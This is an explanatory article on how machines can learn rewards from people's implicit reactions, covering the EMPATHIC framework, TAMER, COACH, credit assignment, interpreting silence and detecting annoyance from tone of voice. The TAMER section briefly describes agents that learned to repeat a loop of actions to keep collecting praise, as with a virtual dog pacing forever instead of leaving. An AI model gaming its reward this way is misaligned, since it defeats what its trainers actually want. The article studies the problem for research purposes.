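# Learning Rewards from Signs of Human Dissatisfaction

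## What is learning from displeasure, and why attempt it?

Learning from displeasure is a machine learning approach in which a system improves by treating people's spontaneous negative reactions (a sigh, a frown, a raised voice, a complaint) as evidence that it did something wrong. Researchers have tried it with robots, voice assistants and chatbots. The general problem, which also covers pleased reactions, is called learning from implicit human feedback. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally.

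For example, someone might ask a voice assistant to dim the lights, meaning the ones in the living room, then sigh and mutter "no" when it dims the kitchen lights instead. A human bystander would understand at once, but to learn from the sigh, software must determine whether it expresses displeasure, whether that displeasure is about the system, which action it concerns, and what would have been better.

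Displeasure can be hard to detect. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) reports on older people who lived with Amazon's Alexa for four weeks while a recorder ran in their homes. Nearly a quarter of their 2,552 requests went wrong. In the most common failure, as in the lights example, Alexa transcribed the words correctly but did something the person had not meant. The researchers noted a reaction to only 18 percent of those failures. Yet participants recognised about 80 percent of all breakdowns, counting the times they simply tried again, so a lack of complaints was a poor sign of satisfaction. Some complaints were also phrased as praise. One man congratulated Alexa on doing a really good job of answering a question he had not asked, which a detector that counts kind words would have scored as approval.

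Even a real sigh may have nothing to do with the lamps; the person may have just opened a bad email. Cui and colleagues point out that the places where people live and work contain much besides the machine and its task. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of how Google's developers write to a coding assistant, lists personality and stress among the things that affect a user's tone.

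Suppose the sigh is about the assistant. In the two seconds before it, the assistant dimmed the kitchen lights, played a chime and announced "OK", and any of the three could have caused the sigh. The delay before people react varies, and sometimes they react early because they see the mistake coming. Working out which action prompted a reaction is called credit assignment.

Displeasure alone also doesn't show what to do instead. If a system dims the kitchen lights and the person says "No", they might have wanted the lights dimmed in the living room, hall or bedroom, or dimmed less in the kitchen. "No, the living room" would settle it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes the polarity of feedback (good or bad) from its contents (what the person wanted), and reports mixed results from training language models on the contents too.

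### Reinforcement learning in brief

Researchers usually treat this as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as which lamps are on and what the person has just asked for. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, such as dimming the kitchen lights or asking "which room?" After each action, the system receives a *reward*, a number for how good the outcome was. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action, usually in the form of a probability for every action in every state.

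The system does not aim for the largest immediate reward. It aims for the largest *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In symbols, the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

with $r_0$ for the first reward, $r_1$ for the second and so on. Since chance plays a part in what happens, the system looks for the policy that makes $G$ as large as possible on average.

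An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the reward is +1 for dimming the right lights, −1 for dimming the wrong ones and 0 for asking a question, and γ is 0.9. An assistant that dims the right lights immediately has a return of 1. If it dims the wrong ones and corrects itself a step later, the return is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. If it asks first and then dims the right ones, the return is 0.9. With an even chance of guessing correctly, guessing has an average return of 0.45, so asking is much better. Guessing is better only when the chance of being right exceeds about 91 percent. The habit of asking follows from the rewards, so nobody has to program it.

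A *Markov decision process* combines these parts with the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and the probability of each starting state. It assumes that someone has specified the rewards. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but in the living room no one has specified a reward, and only the person on the sofa can judge the lighting.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

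One way to get that judgement is to collect *explicit feedback*, an evaluation that the person gives on purpose, such as a button press, a rating, or a choice between two answers. *Implicit feedback* is a reaction that reveals an evaluation even though the person wasn't trying to teach the system.

A frown can be deliberate feedback or a spontaneous reaction, depending on the person's purpose. Cui and colleagues contrast their work with earlier experiments that asked participants to teach a machine with their facial expressions, which made a frown much like a button press. Their own participants knew only that the experimenters were recording their reactions for research.

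The muttered "no" is a borderline case. The speaker addresses it to the assistant, but wants the lights fixed and is not thinking about training. Cui and colleagues have in mind facial expressions, gestures and tones of voice that people do not intend as explicit communication, which fits the sigh better than the word. Researchers who work with chatbots also include corrections and complaints, since a user who types "that's not what I asked" is usually trying to get a better answer rather than to improve the chatbot.

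### The problem stated formally

Cui and colleagues define learning from implicit human feedback by changing the Markov decision process in two places. They replace the written-down reward function with one that exists only in the person, and they add a channel through which the person's reactions reach the system. The result has eight elements:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the lights example |
|---|---|---|
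| $S$ | States, including anything about the person or the surroundings that affects their reactions | Which lamps are on; whether the person is tired |
| $A$ | Actions | Dim the kitchen, dim the living room, ask |
| $T$ | Probability of each next state, given the state and action | The command nearly always works, but a bulb may fail to respond |
| $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ | The person's own reward function, which the system cannot see | Living room dimmed: good. Kitchen dimmed: bad |
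| $X^{\mathcal{H}}$ | The possible observations of the person | A sigh, a "no", silence |
| $\Xi$ | Probability of each observation, given what the system did and what the person values | How likely a sigh is once the kitchen goes dark |
| $d_0$ | Probability of each starting state | Evening, all lamps on |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | The right lights now are worth more than the right lights later |

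The system's goal is to maximise return under $R^{\mathcal{H}}$, a function it cannot observe. It receives only the human's reactions, which arrive at irregular times rather than one per action.

The problem is solvable only because the observation function $\Xi$ lets the system infer the reward from the person's reactions. For example, an assistant might dim the kitchen lights and assign a 50 percent probability to this being a mistake. If we take the chance of an audible reaction to a mistake to be 18 percent, as in the Alexa study, and assume a 2 percent chance of a stray sigh when the lights are right, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a mistake after a sigh at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02), or 90 percent. Silence is very weak evidence, lowering the probability only from 50 percent to about 46.

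That calculation depends entirely on the two percentages, and in practice nobody supplies them. Most of the technical work is in estimating them or, more often, in learning a *reaction mapping*, a function that maps observed cues directly to an estimate of reward. Cui and colleagues' method, EMPATHIC, learns such a mapping from video of people's faces.

The percentages can also change over time. Cui and colleagues assume that what the person values stays fixed, while their reactions change with their expectations of the machine. Someone who has seen the kitchen go dark on nine evenings may not sigh on the tenth. A system that took this silence for success would learn the wrong thing, even if it counted the sighs accurately.

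The formal statement resembles a well-studied one, the *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the system cannot see the state directly and has to infer it from imperfect readings. For example, a robot vacuum might have to work out which room it is in from the walls it bumps into, although its designers have already specified what counts as a clean floor. The lighting software, by contrast, can look up exactly which lamps are on but has to infer whether that lighting was any good. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) sets up the training of language models in a similar way. The actions are pieces of text, and the reward is a score for the person's satisfaction. The system receives only a signal that depends on that score, typically a 1 or a 0 for whether the person reports being satisfied.

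Errors are harder to detect when the uncertainty is about the reward instead of the state. If the vacuum misjudges its location, dirty floors will sooner or later expose the error, because the measure of success does not depend on the robot's beliefs. An assistant that misinterprets sighs has no such independent measure, so it will compute a high return and carry on.

One could use theory to determine what reactions mean. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, made to (approximately) maximise reward. This suits demonstrations, where the person could have shown the robot a different movement, but it suits sighs rather badly because people do not choose them from a set of options. The paper also cautions that a learner may infer the wrong reward if it guesses the unseen options wrongly. The formulation with $\Xi$ assumes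 less about people, but it requires data to find out how they react.

### Why not just ask?

The main reason to learn from displeasure is that users rarely give explicit feedback. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, a method for training language models on users' dissatisfaction, say that 1 to 3 percent of users are willing to give it. That figure is weak evidence by itself because it comes from a company's blog post rather than their own measurements, but direct counts also show that explicit feedback is rare. Nam and colleagues studied 372 Google developers using a coding assistant over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6 percent. Automatic analysis of what they typed detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8 percent of turns, and most of it was negative.

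*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant. Users pressed the dislike button 65 times, but they repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. The three sources count different things (users, turns and sessions), so their percentages can't be compared directly, but explicit ratings are scarce in all of them. Wang and colleagues add that the people who do rate tend to hold extreme opinions, which would make the few ratings a skewed sample too.

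The reluctance makes sense because, as Hong and colleagues observe, pressing the button does almost nothing for the task at hand and brings the user little immediate benefit. Nam and colleagues attribute it to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. Asking for feedback more often may backfire, since earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that frequent requests for ratings can lower satisfaction.

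Reactions, by contrast, occur whether or not anything is learning from them, so using them takes no extra effort from the person. This is Cui and colleagues' main argument for the approach, and it is strongest where people won't press a button to give feedback. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021), which introduced a set of videos of people reacting to Alexa's right and wrong answers, starts from the complaint that voice assistants miss the eye-rolls and head-shakes that signal a mistake. Learning from reactions does require pointing a camera or microphone at people, and Cui and colleagues list recording without consent among the risks.

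However, Cui and colleagues expected implicit feedback to provide less information than explicit feedback in the same amount of time, and to be harder to interpret. The counts from the Chinese assistant support the second expectation. There were only 199 open complaints, about three for every press of the dislike button. Nearly all of the abundant implicit feedback consisted of repeated and rephrased requests, which are much less clear. A person may repeat a question because the answer was bad or because they want to see another version. Hong and colleagues warn about this kind of ambiguity, and give the example of a user who shares an answer, which they might do either to praise it or to complain about it.

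Chang and colleagues provide a rough measure of how little information a single reaction can carry. They showed paid volunteers answers from two language models side by side, recorded mouse and gaze movements about ten times a second, and trained a classifier to predict which answer each person preferred. With the text alone, the classifier was right about 55 percent of the time. Adding mouse and gaze data raised that to 64 percent. By the standard formula from information theory, a guess that is right 64 percent of the time carries about 0.06 bits about a choice between two equally likely options. A reliable click carries one bit, so it would take about 17 such guesses, with independent errors, to match one click.

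Needing seventeen reactions to match one rating is acceptable when reactions outnumber ratings by a hundred to one or more. But that ratio holds only if the errors are random, because random errors cancel out as reactions accumulate. Nam and colleagues describe another kind of error, in which a developer is frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand or pleased with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. If many users share the same misunderstanding, collecting more of their reactions will reinforce the error rather than cancel it out.

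## Which action was the person reacting to, and how does an agent learn from it?

This section assumes that software can already read reactions correctly, and scores every sigh as −1 and every pleased "thanks" as +1. An *agent*, meaning a system that chooses actions, still has to work out which of its actions each score refers to, and what to change. The main methods come from experiments in which people trained agents with explicit feedback, by pressing keys. Scored sighs raise the same two questions, so the methods apply to them too, though some of the methods' assumptions fit sighs less well.

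### TAMER: predicting the person's verdict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Meanwhile the agent builds a model, written $\hat{H}(s,a)$, that predicts the feedback the person would give to action $a$ in state $s$. It repeats three steps:

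1. Collect any feedback that has arrived since the last action. If there is some, compare it with the model's prediction for that action and adjust the model to shrink the error.
2. Observe the new state and predict the feedback for every available action.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction.

Step 1 is ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, as a spam filter learns from messages marked as spam. The lighting assistant might start out predicting slightly more approval for dimming the kitchen lights than the living room lights. A "no" after it dims the kitchen lowers that prediction, so next time it dims the living room. Knox and Stone found that this was enough to make their agents try new actions, because disapproval keeps lowering the predictions for bad actions below those for untried ones. Most reinforcement learning agents need to experiment randomly,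 but these agents need to only if the person doesn't know about some good action or can't judge it.

In step 3 the agent considers only the next piece of feedback, rather than adding up future feedback as it would to compute the return $G$. Knox and Stone's reason is that the person's feedback already takes the action's consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to work them out again. For example, someone is pleased when the assistant asks "which room?" because they expect it to then adjust the right lights.

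An agent that adds up feedback over time can also learn to repeat a loop of actions that keeps earning praise. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which this happened to agents that treated human feedback as ordinary reward. Suppose a trainer teaches a virtual dog to leave a room by giving it +1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step away. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a dog two steps from the door gets a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if it walks out, but 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.3 if it paces back and forth for ever. A dog trained with TAMER compares only the immediate feedback for each step, +1 or 0, so it leaves.

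*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), a study of whether facial expressions could replace the key presses, describes TAMER as reinforcement learning with γ set to 0. Knox and Stone followed TAMER with a version that sets γ close to 1 and does plan for future feedback.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could teach the agent any more. The strongest automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred.

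### Sharing one reaction among several actions

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so the move a key press refers to is usually obvious. Matching a key press to an action is harder in Knox and Stone's other task, Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The agent chooses a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so it has taken several more by the time a person reacts.

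Their solution is to spread the credit or blame according to how long people usually take to react. They describe the delay with a probability distribution $f$. If an action began at time $t^s$ and ended at time $t^e$, and feedback arrived at time $t^f$, the action's share is the probability that the delay falls in the matching range:

$$c = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose each action lasts 0.3 seconds, the person reacts at the 1.0-second mark, and all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely. The person must then be reacting to something that happened between the 0.2-second and 0.8-second marks, a span of 0.6 seconds. Each action's weight is the fraction of that span it fills.

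| Action | Start and end | Time inside the span | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 1/6 |
| Second | 0.3 to 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
| Third | 0.6 to 0.9 s | 0.2 s | 1/3 |
| Fourth | 0.9 to 1.2 s | none | 0 |

TAMER then blends the actions in these proportions, predicts the feedback for the blend, and corrects its model to reduce the error. If all the predictions start at 0, the reaction is −1, and the agent corrects a tenth of its error at a time, the predictions for the three actions fall by about 0.017, 0.05 and 0.033.

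The model assigns the most blame to the second action only because of its timing. If the third action was the real mistake, the model can learn this only from further reactions, and only if the third action sometimes occurs without the second. In the lights example, the model can learn that the assistant's chime is harmless if the chime also follows correct commands and nobody sighs. If the chime followed only the kitchen command, the model could not learn from any number of sighs which of the two caused them.

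Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents with this method. On average, their agents did better over the first five attempts than an automatic learner that Knox and Stone had tuned for twenty attempts, and about as well after that.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the simple model with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from the images on a screen. They used the same integral differently. Instead of sharing one reaction out, they minimise

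$$c\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

for each recent action, where $h$ is the feedback. In the example, the network would move all three predictions towards −1, with the weights determining how strongly. They also allowed for delays of up to 4 seconds, so a single reaction affects many actions.

A network learning from raw images normally needs far more examples than a person can supply, so Warnell and colleagues first trained part of theirs, without any feedback, to compress two screen images into 100 numbers. They also stored each piece of feedback and reused it many times. With 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played the Atari game Bowling better than the people who trained it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, concludes from this that trainers do not need to be experts at the task and that their skill does not limit the agent's.

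No single delay is correct. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and set theirs to 0.2, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second worked for its task and trainers. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds human feedback to a method that learns from demonstrations, compared windows of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 second. The average success rates were 69, 71 and 76 percent, but the standard deviations were above 40 points, so these results are weak evidence about which window is best.

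People waiting to press a key probably react faster than people about to sigh, so these figures may not apply to sighs. Cui and colleagues train their network on stretches of video recorded around events with known rewards, so it can learn the timing from examples and they don't have to choose a delay by hand.

### Expectations change the verdict

TAMER's model assigns one score to each action in each state, as if the person's opinion of it never changed. Knox and Stone suspected that people would instead raise their standards as the agent improved. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the idea by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking over green ones. The workers rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

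The dog was not really learning. In its first two attempts it behaved badly (straight across the green), passably (a detour that avoided the green) or well (the shortest permitted route), depending on the group. In the third attempt every dog took the passable route. Average feedback on the first step of that attempt was +9.8 from people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it behave passably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well. Tiredness can't explain praise turning into punishment, though it could explain why trainers give less feedback over time.

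MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback measures an action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if it first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

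In the lights example, guessing the room gave an average return of 0.45, and asking first gave 0.9. If the assistant has been ignoring all requests, for a return of 0, a guess has an advantage of 0.45 − 0 = +0.45, and the person is pleased that it is at least trying. Once the assistant has learned to ask every time, the same guess has an advantage of 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45, and the person frowns. Asking now has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which would explain why people stop praising behaviour they have come to expect.

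Their learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), adapts an existing family of algorithms called actor-critic methods. In these, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second model that estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. If people's reactions already provide that estimate, the agent doesn't need a critic. COACH puts the feedback $f$ directly into the update:

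$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore raises the action's probability, and negative feedback lowers it. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for common actions receiving more updates than rare ones.

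For fast tasks, COACH applies each reaction to the action a fixed number of steps earlier, and to a fading record of the actions before that, called an *eligibility trace*. Some reactions will therefore also be credited to actions that came before the one the person was reacting to. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of the method still converges if the feedback equals the advantage. The proof relies on the advantages of a policy's own actions averaging to zero, which makes the misplaced reactions cancel out in the long run.

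TAMER and COACH respond differently when praise tapers off. MacGlashan and colleagues used a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds. They trained it with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove off. If TAMER's model had been predicting a reward of 5, for example, a reward of 1 counted as an error of −4 and lowered the predicted reward for staying. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

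COACH learned all five behaviours tested on this robot, each in less than two minutes, while TAMER learned three. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the only trainer had helped design COACH. The two behaviours TAMER failed to learn also depended on training in stages. For one of them, the trainer used a strong reward of +4, which reinforced the whole session because its trace took nearly four minutes to fade by half.

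The virtual-dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual passable route has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it an average of −18.3. That was lower than the average for the good dog that had got worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. People seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's past behaviour and partly against the best route. They also can't see an agent's policy, so they have to infer its usual behaviour from what they have watched.

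The more recent *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) turns the numerical ratings people give in real time into comparisons between moments that are close together, without assuming what people compare an action with. If someone's standards rise over ten minutes, a 6 at the end may reflect better behaviour than an 8 at the start. Two ratings given a few seconds apart probably reflect the same standards, so their order is more reliable than their values.

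### What silence means

Both TAMER and COACH leave the agent unchanged when there is no feedback. For COACH, this follows from the theory, since an action that is no better or worse than usual has an advantage of zero. Knox and Stone's practical reason for doing this in TAMER is that the person may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because they are satisfied.

Silence can be informative, however, if the agent knows the person's habits. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, asked people to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. In 125 of 227 training sessions, people usually rewarded correct moves and said nothing about wrong ones, so silence suggested a mistake. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both. In 6 they usually punished wrong moves and said nothing about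 correct ones, and in the remaining 3 they rarely responded at all.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the full probability model. Let $\mu^+$ be the chance that a person stays silent after a move they consider correct, $\mu^-$ the chance that they stay silent after one they consider wrong, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that they misjudge the move. Then

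$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

A person who rewards freely and rarely punishes might have $\mu^+ = 0.1$, $\mu^- = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The chance of silence is then 0.18 after a correct move and 0.82 after a wrong one. If the agent considered its move 50 percent likely to be correct, silence should lower that estimate to 18 percent. For a person who punishes freely and rarely rewards, the two values of $\mu$ are swapped, and silence should raise the estimate to 82 percent. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal, silence carries no information.

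An agent can learn these habits during training. Once explicit feedback has established the right move in some situations, the agent can count how often the person stayed silent after right and wrong moves in those situations. It can then use those counts to interpret silence in other situations. The dog learned the task perfectly in 50 percent of sessions with this method, compared with 23 percent with a version that ignored silence.

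The benefit depends on who is doing the training. Loftin and colleagues had recruited many of their participants from dog-training forums, where it is common to reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes. They later used paid online workers, who responded to both right and wrong moves in 85 percent of sessions with the dog. People also changed their habits partway through about 15 percent of the sessions in the first of the two volunteer studies.

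People give much less feedback to a machine they live with than to one they have agreed to train. Someone who sighs at 18 percent of mistakes, the rate from the Alexa study, and almost never comments on successes would fall into the smallest group, people who rarely respond at all. Loftin and colleagues call this group's approach impractical. As the earlier calculation showed, silence from such a person is only weak evidence of approval.

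### Early reactions, unrelated reactions and late complaints

The delay distributions assume that a reaction comes at least 0.2 seconds after its cause, but people also react to what they expect to happen. Both of Loftin's papers mention earlier experiments in which trainers gave rewards in anticipation of good actions. Suppose the assistant says "Dimming the kitchen lights" and the person groans before anything changes. The delay rule attributes the groan to the announcement, because nothing else has happened yet. The assistant might then learn to dim the lights without announcing it.

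The rule also blames the agent's actions when the person was reacting to something else. The weights in the worked example add up to 1, so if the person sighed at an email, the three actions still share the full blame. A designer could multiply the weights by the probability that the reaction was about the agent. If that probability were 50 percent, the weights would fall to 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. But the designer would need other evidence to estimate the probability, such as where the person was looking. Cui and colleagues reduced the problem in their experiment by putting participants in an isolated room and tying their pay to the agent's success, which left them little else to react to.

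Unrelated sighs do limited damage if they follow all actions equally often, because they lower every prediction by about the same amount and leave the ranking of actions unchanged. They do more harm when they coincide with particular actions. If someone comes home tired and irritable every evening, just as the agent dims the lights, the agent will underrate dimming.

In conversations, the cause of a complaint may be several turns back. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a cake recipe with the wrong oven temperature, then writes a shopping list and suggests a wine. Two hours later the person types "it burnt". An agent that considers only its actions from the last few seconds would find none to penalise, and one that always penalises its most recent answer would penalise the wine suggestion. An eligibility trace would assign some blame to the recipe, but less than to either of the later answers.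 Knox and Stone designed TAMER for an attentive person who can judge each action almost immediately, and left tasks with delayed results to future work.

Unlike a sigh, a written complaint can make clear which action it is about. "It burnt" can only refer to the recipe, and software that has the whole conversation can make that connection regardless of how much time has passed. "Wrong again" is harder to place because it refers to at least two answers, and the person may not have complained about the earlier one at the time.

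## Can a machine hear displeasure in a voice and learn from it?

Software has to detect a sigh in a recording before it can score the sigh as −1. The recording is a long list of numbers, the air pressure measured thousands of times a second. Speech recognition turns those numbers into words, but the transcript of "the kitchen again" is the same whether the speaker meant it as a calm remark or an accusation. The two differ in *prosody*, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality of the speech.

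### Measuring a tone of voice

*Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog* (Ang, Dhillon and colleagues, 2002) analysed phone calls to automated travel-booking systems. The researchers measured five properties of each utterance and trained a decision tree, which classifies each one through a series of simple tests, such as whether the pitch rose above a certain level.

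| Property | How to measure it | What they found in annoyed callers |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Vibrations of the vocal cords per second | Higher peaks and larger rises |
| Energy | Average of the squared pressure values | Useful, but less so than pitch |
| Speaking rate | Vowels per second, and the length of each sound compared with its usual length | Slower speech, longer sounds |
| Pauses | Longest silence, and the ratio of speech to silence | Little use |
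| Voice quality | Balance of energy between low and high frequencies | Little use |

There is more than one way to put a number on volume. Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, compute two from the pressure values $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{loudness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i|$$

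A recording with the values 2, −2, 2, −2 has a loudness of 2 and an energy of 4. One with the values 1, −1, 3, −3 also has a loudness of 2, but its energy is 5, because squaring gives extra weight to the peaks. Both measures rise when the speaker leans towards the microphone, whatever their mood.

Breazeal and Aryananda (2002), in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, explain that fear, anger and joy all raise the heart rate and blood pressure and dry the mouth, which makes speech faster, louder and higher, with a wider pitch range and more energy at high frequencies. Since joy and anger both have these effects, measurements of these features are better at showing how worked up someone is than whether they are pleased. A shout of delight when the right lights dim could produce much the same measurements as a shout of annoyance.

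Displeasure doesn't always change the measurements in the same direction either. Ang and colleagues' annoyed callers slowed down, although anger is thought to speed speech up. The callers' pitch also rose, but a mother telling a baby "Don't do that!" typically lowers her pitch and speaks in short, forceful bursts, according to research that Breazeal and Aryananda cite. *Acoustic correlates of user response to error in human-computer dialogues*, which used data from the same project as Ang and colleagues, found that maximum pitch and pitch range were the most prominent features of people's responses to errors, while other features mattered for particular kinds of response. A detector trained on frustrated callers might therefore miss someone scolding a robot.

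### When words and tone disagree

Sanoubari, Iscen and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody for Intuitive Robotic Interface Design*, asked ten members of their team to guide a four-legged robot through an obstacle course in whatever way felt natural, while a human operator carried out their instructions. The researchers found most of the commands ambiguous when they tried to interpret them from transcripts. For example, people said a quiet, drawn-out "nice... nice" to encourage the robot to continue, but said "nice" on two level notes, the second lower than the first, to tell it to stop. A system that scored every "nice" as +1 would have misread the second use. This evidence comes from the researchers' own interpretation of an hour and a half of video, so it shows that such cases occur but not how common they are.

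Sarcasm produces a similar mismatch, as with the man who congratulated Alexa on its wrong answer. His tone may have revealed the sarcasm, but people are also sarcastic in an even voice, which leaves only the context as a clue.

Tone can mislead as well. People who think a machine has misheard them often exaggerate their pronunciation ("the LIV-ing ROOM"), which is called *hyperarticulation*. It sounds like exasperation, so Ang and colleagues had people mark it by hand to test whether it helped detect annoyance. It did not, because callers often showed one without the other. Of the three speaking styles they marked, only a raised voice helped.

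### Detecting annoyance on the telephone

Ang and colleagues had five students listen to 21,899 utterances from 837 calls and label each one neutral, annoyed, frustrated, tired, amused or other. Most utterances had labels from at least two students. Even with "annoyed" and "frustrated" merged into one category, the students agreed only about 71 percent of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.47. Further training did not improve it. Many of the utterances were a single "yes" or "no", so the students had very little speech to judge. The two most experienced labellers then settled the disputed cases together, and the researchers treated the resulting labels as correct.

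The table shows how often the classifier matched those answers when separating annoyed or frustrated utterances from all others. The researchers weighted the two groups equally, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The words alone | 65.6% |
| Whether the caller was repeating or correcting a request | 69.8% |
| Prosody | 71.1% |
| Prosody and repetition | 75.2% |
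| Prosody, repetition and hand-marked speaking style | 80.2% |

Tone was more informative than the words, but only slightly more informative than knowing that the caller was asking again. People had marked the repetitions by hand, so the fully automatic result is the 71.1 percent for prosody. That figure barely changed when speech recognition software supplied the words and their timing, even though the software got more than a quarter of the words wrong.

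Ang and colleagues describe this accuracy as on a par with human agreement, since pairs of labellers matched each other 72.6 percent of the time on the same measure. However, individual labellers matched the final answers 83.9 percent of the time. The second figure overstates human performance, because the labellers' own labels helped to determine the final answers. A fair figure probably lies between the two.

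Equal weighting also makes the detector look more useful than it would be on a real telephone line, because only about 9 percent of the labels for actual speech were "annoyed" or "frustrated". Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 75 percent and a false-alarm rate of 25 percent. In 1,000 utterances, it would flag about 68 of the 90 annoyed or frustrated ones and about 228 of the 910 others, so fewer than one in four of its flags would be correct.

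Strong displeasure was easier to detect. Prosody alone separated frustrated utterances from the rest with 84 percent accuracy. That estimate is rough because the students had used the "frustrated" label only 358 times. The callers were not booking real trips, which the researchers think made them less frustrated than real customers would have been.

*Towards Continuous Estimation of Dissatisfaction in Spoken Dialog* later studied the problem in conversations between two people. Its prosodic model scored 0.62, compared with 0.39 for a simple baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1 that depends mostly on how many of the flags are correct. The paper also discusses what such a detector would need to be useful in practice.

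Decision trees built on hand-picked measurements are an old technique. Neural networks can now learn directly from recordings, and some language models accept audio, so a single system can use the words, the tone and the earlier conversation together. That should help with cases like "nice" and sarcasm. But better software doesn't remove the disagreement among listeners. If two people hear the same "no" and only one thinks the speaker is annoyed, no detector can match both.

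### Scolding a robot

Breazeal and Aryananda avoided much of this ambiguity by building a robot that people would talk to as if it were a baby. Kismet had large eyes, movable ears and an infant-like face, and people spoke to it in the exaggerated tones that parents use. Parents tend to praise with a pitch that rises and then falls, and to prohibit in low, forceful bursts. Kismet's software used such patterns to sort speech into approval, prohibition, attempts to get the robot's attention, soothing and neutral talk, without recognising any words.

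The researchers trained the software on 726 utterances from two women who often worked with Kismet. It classified 82 percent of 371 new utterances from the same women correctly, including 78 of 80 prohibitions. They then invited five other women, who spoke to the robot in English, Russian, French, German or Indonesian. An observer rated how strongly each utterance conveyed its message, which made a large difference to the results for prohibitions:

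| Strength of the prohibition | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|
| Strong | 20 of 23 |
| Medium | 12 of 36 |
| Weak | 6 of 20 |

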